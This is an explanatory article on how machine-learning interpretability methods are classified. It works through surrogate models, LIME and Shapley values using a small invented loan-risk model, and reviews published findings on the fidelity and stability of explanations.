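# How interpretability methods are classified, and why the field has no agreed terms

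## What interpretability methods are, and the questions used to sort them

Interpretability methods help people understand what a machine-learning model does and why. The field is also called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) or interpretable machine learning. Researchers disagree about whether and how these terms differ, but "interpretability" can cover all of them.

People want interpretability methods for different reasons. Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, mention developers looking for the cause of wrong predictions, analysts hoping a model has found a relationship nobody knew about, and laws that require reasons for automated decisions. The companies that build the most advanced AI have a more basic need to understand what their own AI is doing, and each now has a team working on this, according to Axios'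 *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Whether every model needs an explanation is debatable. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, cite a panel of 37 cancer-medicine experts who rated good performance as essential for AI-based biomarkers and explainability as only recommended. They themselves think explanations are not always necessary but do much to build trust, especially when a tool is new or the stakes are high.

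### What a model looks like inside

A model is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a number or a category, called a prediction. In machine learning, unlike ordinary programming, nobody writes this function by hand. As Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) explain in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, people formulate the task and collect examples with known answers, and a learning algorithm then searches for the rule that performs best. The resulting rule can be one that no person would have written, and it has no designer whose reasons one could look up.

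A small invented model makes this concrete. A bank predicts the risk, in percent, that an applicant will default on a loan. It uses two features, each either 0 or 1: M, a missed payment in the past, and D, high debt. The rule is

risk = 10 + 20M + 40MD

| Applicant | M | D | Predicted risk | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| Missed payment only | 1 | 0 | 30% | 10% |
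| High debt only | 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 70% | 40% |

The average prediction is 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 70 = 36%. Most of the difficulty in explaining this model comes from two facts. First, high debt has no effect on its own, because the product MD is zero unless both features are 1. Second, the two features tend to occur together. 80% of applicants with high debt have missed a payment, compared with 20% of those with low debt.

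One way to store the rule is as a decision tree, a hierarchy of tests. Google's *Decision trees*, written for students, describes a tree in which every branching point holds a condition and every end point, or leaf, holds a prediction. The loan tree first checks for a missed payment. Applicants without one get 10%. The rest are tested on debt and get either 30% or 70%. The tree has three leaves, and anyone can trace a given applicant's path through it.

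The algorithm finds the tests itself. According to *Decision Trees*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, it tries the candidate splits at a node, keeps the one that leaves the resulting groups most uniform, then does the same inside each group. The page's example tree sorts iris flowers into three species using only two cut-offs on petal width, 0.80 and 1.75 centimetres. Trees of that size are easy to read, but a tree can also have hundreds of leaves, as Maksymiuk and colleagues point out, and then it is hard to grasp as a whole. Single trees are also unstable, since a slight change in the training data may produce a completely different one.

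The usual way to reduce the instability is to combine many trees into a tree ensemble, but this makes the model harder to read. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes the two best-known kinds. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the data and averages their predictions, so that some of the errors cancel. Gradient boosting adds shallow trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The loan rule can be written as two boosted trees: one gives 10 or 30 depending on the missed payment, and the other adds 40 for applicants with both problems and 0 for everyone else. The second tree needs two tests in a row, because no sum of single-test trees could reproduce a rule in which debt matters only in combination with a missed payment. Two trees are still easy to read, but boosted models in practice have hundreds, and a hundred trees with six levels of tests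 can have 6,400 leaves in total.

A neural network has no readable tests and instead passes the features through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. One unit is enough for the loan rule if it computes M + D − 1 and turns negative results into zero. Its output is then 1 for applicants with both problems and 0 for all others, so 10 + 20M + 40 × (the unit's output) gives every row of the table. Even in a network this small, a reader has to work out that the numbers 1, 1 and −1 make the unit detect "both". In realistic networks a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, sees no chance that a human could follow them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI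 company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that looking inside generative AI reveals "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

This is why people call ensembles and networks black boxes, though the phrase is a little misleading. The owner of such a model can print every split and weight, but there are far too many to hold in mind. An outsider who can only send cases to a vendor's model and get back predictions faces a black box in a stricter sense, and has fewer methods to choose from.

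### Five questions to put to a method

One question is whether the model is understandable by design, which researchers call ante-hoc (or intrinsic) interpretability, or is explained after training, which they call post-hoc interpretability. The three-leaf loan tree is an ante-hoc example. Permutation importance is a post-hoc method in which an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows.

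The advantage of ante-hoc methods is that the model is its own explanation. Maksymiuk and colleagues call such explanations accurate and complete, and expect methods for complicated models to give only a rough approximation. But ante-hoc models may perform worse. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, a comparison of image classifiers, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) argue that regressions and shallow trees cannot capture the features that competitive image recognition requires. This is a good argument about images, but it is much weaker for a bank with a table of a few dozen columns. Models can also be "understandable by design" to different degrees. Molnar would reserve the label "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees, though a reader can still make sense of single coefficients in a regression with hundreds of them.

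Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method uses the internal structure of one kind of model, such as the splits of a tree or the gradients of a network (how fast the output changes as each input changes). Molnar describes the model-agnostic procedure as sampling data, altering it, collecting the model's new predictions and aggregating them. For the loan applicant with both problems, an analyst could set D to 0 and run the model again. The prediction drops from 70% to 30% whether the bank stored its rule as a tree, a boosted pair or a network, because all three give identical outputs. A count of the splits that use debt would not apply to the network, which has no splits.

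In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which draws together more than 50 earlier surveys, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) consider it important that model-agnostic methods give the same explanation for equivalent models. They note that for model-specific methods, it may even be desirable for the explanation to depend on the architecture, for example when the goal is to examine the architecture. They also describe an intermediate group of methods that need some of a network's internal outputs but not its full design.

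Agnostic methods let an analyst compare a forest and a network in the same way, which is a large practical advantage. But Carrillo and colleagues warn that these methods can be slow and that their results vary with the sample of cases the analyst draws. Testing an image one pixel at a time requires running the model once per pixel, which Stefani and colleagues say can take several hours for one image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176 runs. Covering blocks of 10 by 10 pixels instead cuts the number of runs about a hundredfold but gives a coarser result. A gradient method, by contrast, gets a value for every pixel from a single backward pass through the network.

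Then there is scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global one concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Switching debt from high to low lowers the risk by 40 points for the applicant with both problems, which is a local finding. Stefani and colleagues define a global explanation as the average of local ones over the data, or some similar summary:

global explanation = E[local explanation of case x], with x drawn from the data

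Half of all applicants have missed a payment, and the switch is worth 40 points for them and nothing for the other half, so the average effect of high debt is 20 points, even though no applicant has an effect of 20. A global explanation can also be given without averaging, as with the printed loan tree, which describes the whole model. Other explanations cover a group of cases, which falls between a single case and the whole model. Innani and colleagues give these explanations their own level because pathologists often want an account of a whole tissue slide, which is more than one patch of tissue and less than a population of patients.

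Explanations take many forms. The most familiar is feature attribution, a set of numbers measuring how much each feature contributed to one prediction, often drawn as a heatmap if the features are pixels. Schwalbe and Finzel also list rules, plots, typical examples and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the output to change. For the loan applicant, a counterfactual is "With low debt, the predicted risk would have been 30%", and a rule is "A missed payment and high debt together give 70%". Both are true of the same prediction, but the applicant will probably have more use for the counterfactual, and an auditor for the rule.

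The last question is whether a method uses the response of the person who receives the explanation. Most methods are static, meaning that one person produces an explanation and another reads it. In EluciDebug, which Schwalbe and Finzel give as an example of an interactive system, users can change the feature weights themselves. A loan officer with such a tool who thought that debt counted for too much could lower its weight, and later predictions would change. Schwalbe and Finzel also count exploration as interaction, for instance when a user clicks through several views of one explanation. It helps to treat exploration separately, because in visual analytics a person examines a model through interactive graphics without changing it, whereas in an interactive method, in the narrower sense, the person's response changes the model or the explanation.

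### Why one method has five answers

These questions are separate, so each method has an answer to every one of them, and answering one leaves the others largely open. Innani and colleagues make this point explicitly for timing, access and scope. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, in an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of computing permutation importance for a decision tree, which applies a post-hoc method to a model that was already readable.

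| Method | Timing | Access | Scope | Form | Does a response feed back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a short decision tree | by design | tree structure | whole model or one path | rules | no |
| Permutation importance | after training | inputs and outputs | whole model | ranking of features | no |
| LIME (fits a simple linear model around one case) | after training | inputs and outputs | one prediction | feature attribution | no |
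| Grad-CAM (marks the image regions that raised a score) | after training | network gradients and activations | one prediction | heatmap | no |
| CAIPI (shows LIME explanations for people to correct) | after training | inputs and outputs | one prediction | feature attribution | yes, it changes the training data |

LIME and CAIPI differ only in the last column. Not every combination of entries exists. Schwalbe and Finzel observe that transparent-by-design models are always model-specific, because their readability depends on their particular structure. Some combinations are also far more common than others. In computational pathology, for example, most methods are post-hoc, model-specific and local. Textbooks tend to cover only those three distinctions, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) does when it introduces the subject, and leave the form of the answer and the role of the person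 to more specialised works.

Interpretability methods can be conveniently grouped into five families: model-agnostic methods such as surrogates (simple models that imitate complex ones) and Shapley values (a way to divide a prediction among its features), methods for tree ensembles, methods for neural networks, visual analytics, and interactive methods. The families can overlap because this grouping mixes two of the sorting questions. The first three families differ in the access they need, and the other two in what the person does. For example, an analyst who explores a chart of Shapley values computed from the splits of a random forest is using methods from three families, and different authors may classify that work differently.

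All five can be used for the same task. The loan applicant with a missed payment and high debt has a predicted risk of 70%, 34 points above the average, and wants to know how much the high debt matters. Without the debt, the prediction would be 40 points lower. The same debt adds nothing for someone who has never missed a payment, and it adds 20 points on average across all applicants. These figures are all correct, but they differ because they rest on different comparisons. Choosing a method therefore largely means choosing which comparison to make.

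## Surrogate models: imitating any model with a simpler one

A surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to the predictions of a complex model and then interprets in its place. The method is model-agnostic, meaning it works with any kind of complex model. A global surrogate imitates the complex model across the whole population of cases, and a local surrogate imitates it around one case.

### Global surrogates

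Lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) break the procedure into small steps. The analyst picks a dataset, either the model's own training data or new data with a similar distribution, and collects the model's prediction for every case in it. The analyst then chooses a readable type of model, such as a linear regression, a decision tree or a set of rules, trains it to reproduce the collected predictions, measures how well it does so, and interprets it. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* applies a three-step version to car-insurance prices, where an insurer wants to keep the predictive power of a black box and still be able to explain it.

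The surrogate learns what the model predicts, which may differ from what really happens. If a bank's model overestimates the risk of self-employed applicants, a good surrogate will overestimate it too. Fidelity, the agreement between surrogate and model, is therefore a separate matter from accuracy. For numerical predictions, the usual measures of fidelity are the mean squared error and R-squared:

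R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and model) / (variance of the model's predictions)

R-squared is 1 for a perfect imitation, 0 for a surrogate that does only as well as repeating the model's average prediction, and negative for one that does worse. For yes-or-no decisions, the analyst can count how often the two models agree.

For the loan model, the best linear surrogate is 6 + 40M + 20D if we weight each type of applicant by its share of the population.

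| Applicant | Share | Model | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 10% | 6% | −4 |
| Missed payment only | 10% | 30% | 46% | +16 |
| High debt only | 10% | 10% | 26% | +16 |
| Both | 40% | 70% | 66% | −4 |

The mean squared error is 0.8 × 4² + 0.2 × 16² = 64, and the variance of the model's predictions is 804, so R-squared is 1 − 64/804 = 0.92. R-squared is high even though the surrogate is 16 points off for every applicant with exactly one of the two problems, because those applicants make up only a fifth of the population. The surrogate also adds 20 points for high debt whether or not the applicant has missed a payment, although high debt alone adds nothing in the model.

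An agreement rate can hide even more. If the bank refuses everyone with a risk above 50%, the model and the surrogate make the same decision about every applicant, since each refuses only applicants with both problems. If the cut-off is 40%, they disagree about applicants whose only problem is a missed payment, and the agreement rate falls to 90%.

The type of surrogate also affects which features appear to matter. A tree with a single test would split on the missed payment and predict 10% for applicants without one and 62% for the rest. This tree leaves out debt entirely, yet its R-squared is still 0.84. The earlier surrogate also scores well, but in it debt affects every applicant's prediction. A tree with two tests would copy this small model exactly, but an exact copy of a model with hundreds of interacting features would usually be as hard to read as the original.

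Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's main criticism of global surrogates, in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), is that the surrogates are often either unreadable or too simplistic. One compromise is to split the data into regions and fit a separate surrogate in each. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes such a method, PALM, in which a decision tree splits the data and a sub-model in each leaf imitates the black box there. On the loan data, one split by missed payments would be enough, with the constant 10 as the surrogate on one side and 30 + 40D on the other.

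### LIME: a surrogate for one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the model only for inputs close to one case. The same three researchers introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

LIME first represents the case as parts that a person can recognise, each of which can be present or absent. These are words for a text and patches of similar pixels for an image, even if the model itself works on something less readable. LIME then makes thousands of variants of the case by removing parts at random (deleting words or greying out patches) and runs the model on each one. Variants further from the original get less weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted results, and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

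In mathematical terms, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and the loss L is the weighted squared error over the variants z:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

The number σ, called the kernel width, sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. The penalty could be the depth of a tree or the number of terms in a regression. Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any linear model with more than K terms, which caps the explanation at K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits the model on those features by least squares. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, also uses weighted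 linear regression, but with different weights.

The time needed to explain a prediction depends on how fast the model runs. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction took less than three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, and about ten minutes for the image network Inception.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME's explanations on models whose features they could inspect directly. These were logistic regressions and decision trees that classified product reviews using at most ten features per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features these models used, which is good evidence that it can find the right features, at least in simple models. The test did not measure whether LIME's coefficients were the right size.

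They also tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. One of their text classifiers distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". Its accuracy was 57% on web pages about the same subjects. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A rough explanation is enough to expose flaws this large, but the loan applicant who asks how much the debt matters needs a more exact one.

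### How near is near enough?

The applicant with a missed payment and high debt makes a convenient test, because there are only four possible inputs and LIME's random sampling becomes unnecessary. Suppose the applicant's own case has weight 1, the two cases that differ in one feature have weight 1/2, and the case that differs in both has weight 1/4. The weighted linear fit then gives 46.7 points for the missed payment and 26.7 for the debt. With weights of 1, 1/10 and 1/100, it gives 56.4 and 36.4. In general, if every changed feature multiplies the weight by q, the coefficients are

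missed payment = 20 + 40/(1 + q), high debt = 40/(1 + q)

| q | Missed payment | High debt | Fitted risk for this applicant (true value 70) | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all four count equally) | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 1/2 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 65.6 | 0.89 |
| 1/10 | 56.4 | 36.4 | 69.7 | 0.97 |
| close to 0 | 60 | 40 | 70 | close to 1 |

So the share of the risk that LIME attributes to debt can double without any change in the model or the applicant. The numbers differ because they describe neighbourhoods of different widths, and none is a mistake. A very narrow neighbourhood gives the effect of changing one thing about this applicant, such as the 40-point drop in risk from removing only the debt. A wide neighbourhood includes people without a missed payment, for whom debt has no effect. An applicant deciding whether to pay off the debt needs the narrow version. But the narrow fit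 is useless further away: with q = 1/10, it predicts a risk of −23% for someone with neither problem.

The kernel width should therefore depend on the question, and a LIME coefficient means little unless the reader knows the width. Many users probably keep the default of ¾√n for n features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu consider too large to be truly local (*Beyond Linear Surrogates*, 2025).

No width solves the other problem. The combination of missed payment and debt contributes 40 of the applicant's 70 points, but a linear model has no term for a combination, so the fit assigns 40/(1 + q) of those points to each feature. The same thing happens with text. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a neural network that correctly read "This is not bad." as positive, and the explanation gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two together made the sentence positive. A tight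 cap on the number of features would make the loan applicant's explanation worse. With K = 1 and q = 1/2, LIME would report 46.7 points for the missed payment and leave out the debt.

### More flexible surrogates

One remedy is to replace the straight line with something that can bend. Shrestha and colleagues built a variant called HF-LIME, whose surrogate consists of linear pieces joined at kinks and can include products of features. LIME draws variants widely and gives distant ones less weight, while HF-LIME draws them directly from a ball around the case being explained. In tests on five datasets, with three types of black box and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. The error was measured on 50,000 synthetic samples.

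Much of that gain seems to come from the sampling. An earlier method, LEMON, draws its samples from the same kind of ball but keeps the linear surrogate, and its error was 47% below LIME's. HF-LIME improved on LEMON by a further 32%, though not in every case. At the default width, LEMON had the smaller error for a neural network trained on breast-cancer data (0.228 against 0.287). The test samples also came from the distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME use for training, which may have favoured both over LIME.

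Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, tried a decision tree with softened splits, which they could fine-tune like a neural network. They used it to imitate a network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. On California house prices, R-squared rose from 0.297 with a linear surrogate to 0.960 with the soft tree, though an ordinary tree reached 0.890. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate scored higher, at 0.865 against 0.713. No type of surrogate seems safe to choose without checking.

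Flexible surrogates may also be less stable, meaning that repeated runs on the same case give different explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure stability as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of coefficient vectors from repeated runs, where

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

On images of handwritten digits, stability fell from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816 with the soft tree. The paper suggests that such variation can even be useful, because it raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but this doesn't help a person who receives only one. High stability doesn't by itself show that a surrogate is good. The linear surrogate for California house prices had a stability of 0.999 but a fidelity of 0.297.

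Cosine similarity can also be high when coefficients differ substantially, because it compares only the direction of two vectors. The loan coefficients (40, 20) and (60, 40) have a similarity of 0.99, although debt counts for twice as much in the second. Most stability scores in the comparison were above 0.95, but explanations with scores that high could still differ in ways that would matter a great deal to an applicant.

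### Faithful on average, wrong at the case itself

A single fidelity score averages over a neighbourhood, and most of that neighbourhood may lie far from the case being explained. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 places where the network was almost exactly undecided, and fitted a local surrogate at each. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the case. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the overall score. At the case itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Models are hard to imitate at the boundary between two classes, and surrogates may do better elsewhere, but people are most likely to want explanations of borderline cases.

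Burger also scores surrogates against a simple reference, such as a constant prediction:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared error) / (reference's squared error)

By this measure, the surrogates looked useful over the whole neighbourhood, with a skill of 0.74, but much less useful near the case, with a skill of 0.26.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found the same weakness in LIME on real data. They trained neural networks on 16 datasets, picked ten cases from each, and limited each explanation to five coefficients. In all 160 cases, LIME's surrogate failed to reproduce the model's prediction for the case it was meant to explain. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.78 across datasets. The loan fit with q = 1/2 also has this fault, since it gives the applicant a risk of 65.6% where the model gives 70%.

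They fix this by requiring the surrogate to match the model's prediction for the case being explained, which they call anchoring. For the loan applicant, an anchored fit with q = 1/2 gives 50 points for the missed payment and 30 for the debt. It matches the 70% exactly, but its weighted error over the four inputs is slightly larger (200 against 178). LIME likewise had better average fidelity on several of the 16 datasets, because it did not have to match the prediction for the case itself.

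To judge whether this freedom does harm, Koriche and colleagues also took all the inputs to which the explanation assigns the same score as the original case, and measured how far the model's predictions for them differ from its prediction for the original. LIME did worse than the exact anchored method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. Its error was typically 1.3 times as large, and six times as large on credit approvals. More data did not help LIME. Anchored surrogates with 100 samples beat LIME with 100,000 on the four datasets where they varied the sample size. They conclude that an explanation can be faithful on average and yet "wrong precisely where the user reads it". Their methods' better results on this second measure are unsurprising, because they designed the methods with it in mind, but the missed predictions are a defect by any standard.

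Another approach is to test the coefficients directly. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates as

infidelity = average of (change predicted by the coefficients − change in the model's output)²

over a chosen set of changes to the input. For the loan applicant, the coefficients 46.7 and 26.7 miss by 13.3 points whether the analyst removes the missed payment, the debt or both. The coefficients 56.4 and 36.4 miss by only 3.6 points when one problem goes, but by 32.7 when both go. Which explanation scores better depends on how often the test removes both, so the choice of neighbourhood comes back in the evaluation.

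### Impossible cases and changing coefficients

Some of the variants a surrogate trains on could never occur, so the surrogate partly describes how the model treats impossible inputs. Burger took five numerical features from US census records and added random noise to them, as some perturbation methods do. About 73% of the resulting people were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero gains and zero losses, the noise has a 50% chance of making each value negative, and so a 75% chance of making at least one negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. LIME's own sampler, on a different set of six features, produced only 0.2% impossible people, but a detector flagged 36% of its variants as unusual, compared with 10% of real records.

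The sampling also affects which feature appears most important. For 250 people in the census data, Burger fitted local surrogates to a random forest, first on real nearby records and then on the same records with some or all feature columns shuffled. Shuffling changed the top feature for 16% to 20% of people, although fidelity was practically the same (a squared error between 0.0064 and 0.0066). Even a fresh draw of real records changed it for 8%. With LIME's own sampler, the top feature changed for 90%, and fidelity was also worse.

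Small changes to the case itself have a similar effect. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) used 253 records on malnutrition in Madagascar. They added slight noise to each of 30 test cases ten times and compared the explanations before and after, with a score of 1 meaning no change. LIME scored between 0.66 and 0.76 on all six of their models. SHAP, a group of methods that use Shapley values, scored 0.90 on a random forest and 0.98 on a gradient-boosted model, but slightly less than LIME on a neural network. The 0.98 overstates SHAP's stability, because for some cases SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero, and explanations that are all zeros cannot differ.

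The audit's fidelity scores are unfortunately of little use. The formula is

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top features)| / |f(x)|

and Ralinirina and colleagues read a value near 1 as a sign that the top features matter to the model. But the formula gives 1 when removing those features changes nothing. For the loan applicant, removing the debt gives 1 − 40/70 = 0.43, while removing a feature that the model ignores would give a perfect score. Their overall "Trust Score" averages this number with robustness and is just as hard to interpret.

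### Does matching the outputs mean matching the reasons?

The advantages of surrogates are largely practical. Like other model-agnostic methods, they let people compare very different models, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a company can also switch to a more accurate model without teaching its staff a new kind of explanation. The explanation can also be adapted to the reader, since people differ greatly in how long an explanation they will tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently went through 29,050. People without access to a model's internals may have no alternative.

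The main objection is that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Suppose all of the bank's applicants had either both problems or neither. The surrogates 10 + 60M and 10 + 60D would both have perfect fidelity, although the first uses only the missed payment and the second only the debt. To tell which is closer to the original model, the analyst would have to test the model on applicants with just one problem, and the data contains none. Burger's census experiment is a milder case, in which the surrogates had different coefficients but nearly equal fidelity.

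How serious this is depends on what the reader means by a reason. If the applicant wants to know what would lower the risk, a surrogate is good enough if its output changes as the model's does when the relevant inputs change. An engineer who wants to know how the network computes its answer cannot learn this from outputs alone, however closely the surrogate matches them.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and rejects the whole approach for decisions with serious consequences. Rudin argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that the solution is to build models people can understand in the first place. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a readable model may be preferable when it is equally accurate, and that the law may sometimes demand exact explanations. They therefore disagree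 with Rudin partly about how often a readable model can be as accurate. On the loan data, the two-test tree copies the model perfectly, so it could make the decisions itself and a surrogate would be pointless.

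## Shapley values: dividing one prediction among its inputs

Shapley values divide the joint effect of the missed payment and the debt by a fixed rule, whereas LIME's division depends on a kernel width that somebody has to choose. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 for cooperative game theory, to divide what a group of players earn together. To explain a prediction, an analyst treats the features as the players and the prediction as the earnings.

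### The rule and its axioms

A coalition is any set of players, including the empty set, and a value function v gives the earnings of each coalition. For a model, v is the prediction when only the features in the coalition are known. If we set features outside the coalition to 0 for now, the values for the applicant with a missed payment (M) and high debt (D) are v(none) = 10, v(M) = 30, v(D) = 10 and v(both) = 70.

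The marginal contribution of a feature is the change in v when the feature joins a coalition, and it depends on which features are already there. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions over every order in which the features could arrive. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Missed payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then debt | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
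| Debt, then missed payment | 70 − 10 = 60 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 20 |

With d features there are d! orders, but many of them put the same features ahead of feature i. Grouping those orders gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three features, this probability is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 for the one coalition with two members.

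The usual reason for preferring this formula is that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms, for every value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state them roughly as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all features) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
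- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The loan model shows why the axioms allow only one division. Its value function is a constant 10, plus 20 when the missed payment is present, plus 40 when both features are present. Debt never adds anything to the 20-point part, so the missed payment must get all 20. The two features are interchangeable in the 40-point part, so each must get 20. Linearity requires adding these shares, which gives the missed payment 40 and debt 20. The same reasoning works for any value function, because each one is a constant plus parts that add a fixed amount only when all the features in some set are present.

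*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized the method in machine learning under the name SHAP. It starts from somewhat different conditions. One is consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. LIME can violate this condition with its usual weights.

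### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to substitute a value for it. The calculation above took its values from a baseline, a fixed reference input, which here was an applicant with neither problem. Other value functions draw the substitute values from the population.

The marginal version keeps the known features at the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, ignoring any link between them. ("Marginal" here refers to a feature's distribution in the population and has nothing to do with marginal contributions.) With nothing known, the value is the average prediction, 36. Half of all applicants have high debt, so v(M) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 50. Half have missed a payment, so v(D) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 40. This gives

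missed payment = ½ × [(50 − 36) + (70 − 40)] = 22

high debt = ½ × [(40 − 36) + (70 − 50)] = 12

The conditional version averages only over applicants who share the known features. Of those with a missed payment, 80% also have high debt, so v(M) = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62. Of those with high debt, 80% have missed a payment, so v(D) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 70 = 58. Now

missed payment = ½ × [(62 − 36) + (70 − 58)] = 19

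high debt = ½ × [(58 − 36) + (70 − 62)] = 15

| Value function | v(none) | v(M) | v(D) | v(both) | Missed payment | High debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 36 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Conditional | 36 | 62 | 58 | 70 | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| Baseline: neither problem | 10 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Baseline: missed payment only | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

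Each row measures something different. The marginal values show how the output moves away from the average as someone enters this applicant's data into the model one field at a time. The conditional values show how a person's best guess of the output changes as they learn each fact about the applicant. Debt gets more credit here because high debt suggests a missed payment. The baseline values show the gap between this applicant and one other applicant, so they add up to 60 or 40 instead of 34.

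The marginal values are also the average of the baseline values when each applicant in the population serves as the baseline in turn. The debt gets 20 points in 40% of these comparisons, 40 points in 10% and none in the rest, for an average of 12. The average is so low partly because many of the comparisons are with people who have the same debt.

Paying off the debt would lower this applicant's predicted risk by 40 points, but the debt's attribution is that large only in the last row. Reading an attribution as the effect of changing an input is a common mistake, and Sarpong and Commey have found it in published applied work. For an applicant whose only problem is high debt, paying it off would not change the predicted risk, but the debt's attribution is still 2 points in the marginal version and 11 in the conditional one.

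All four rows satisfy the four axioms, because the axioms apply to the value function and not to the model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the uniqueness result is meaningless because the value function can be chosen in many ways. That seems a little too strong, since the result still rules out other ways of dividing the total once the value function is fixed. But the result gives no reason to prefer 22 and 12 to 19 and 15.

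### Marginal or conditional?

The dispute began when Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, which are hard to compute, and approximated them with marginal ones by treating the features as independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that this assumption can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model, and developed a better approximation of the conditional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place.

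Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two yes-or-no features and outputs the first. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 1 half the time, so the average output is 1/2. For a case where both are 1, learning either feature raises the conditional average to 1. The second feature therefore gets 1/2 × [(1 − 1/2) + (1 − 1)] = 1/4, as much as the first, although the model never uses it. With marginal averages, the second feature gets zero.

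The general argument for the marginal version is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes debt or missed payments in the world. To measure the effect of one input, an analyst should set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the marginal version does. Many papers therefore call this version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". The intervention changes only the numbers that go into the model, so the analyst needs no theory of how debt affects people's lives.

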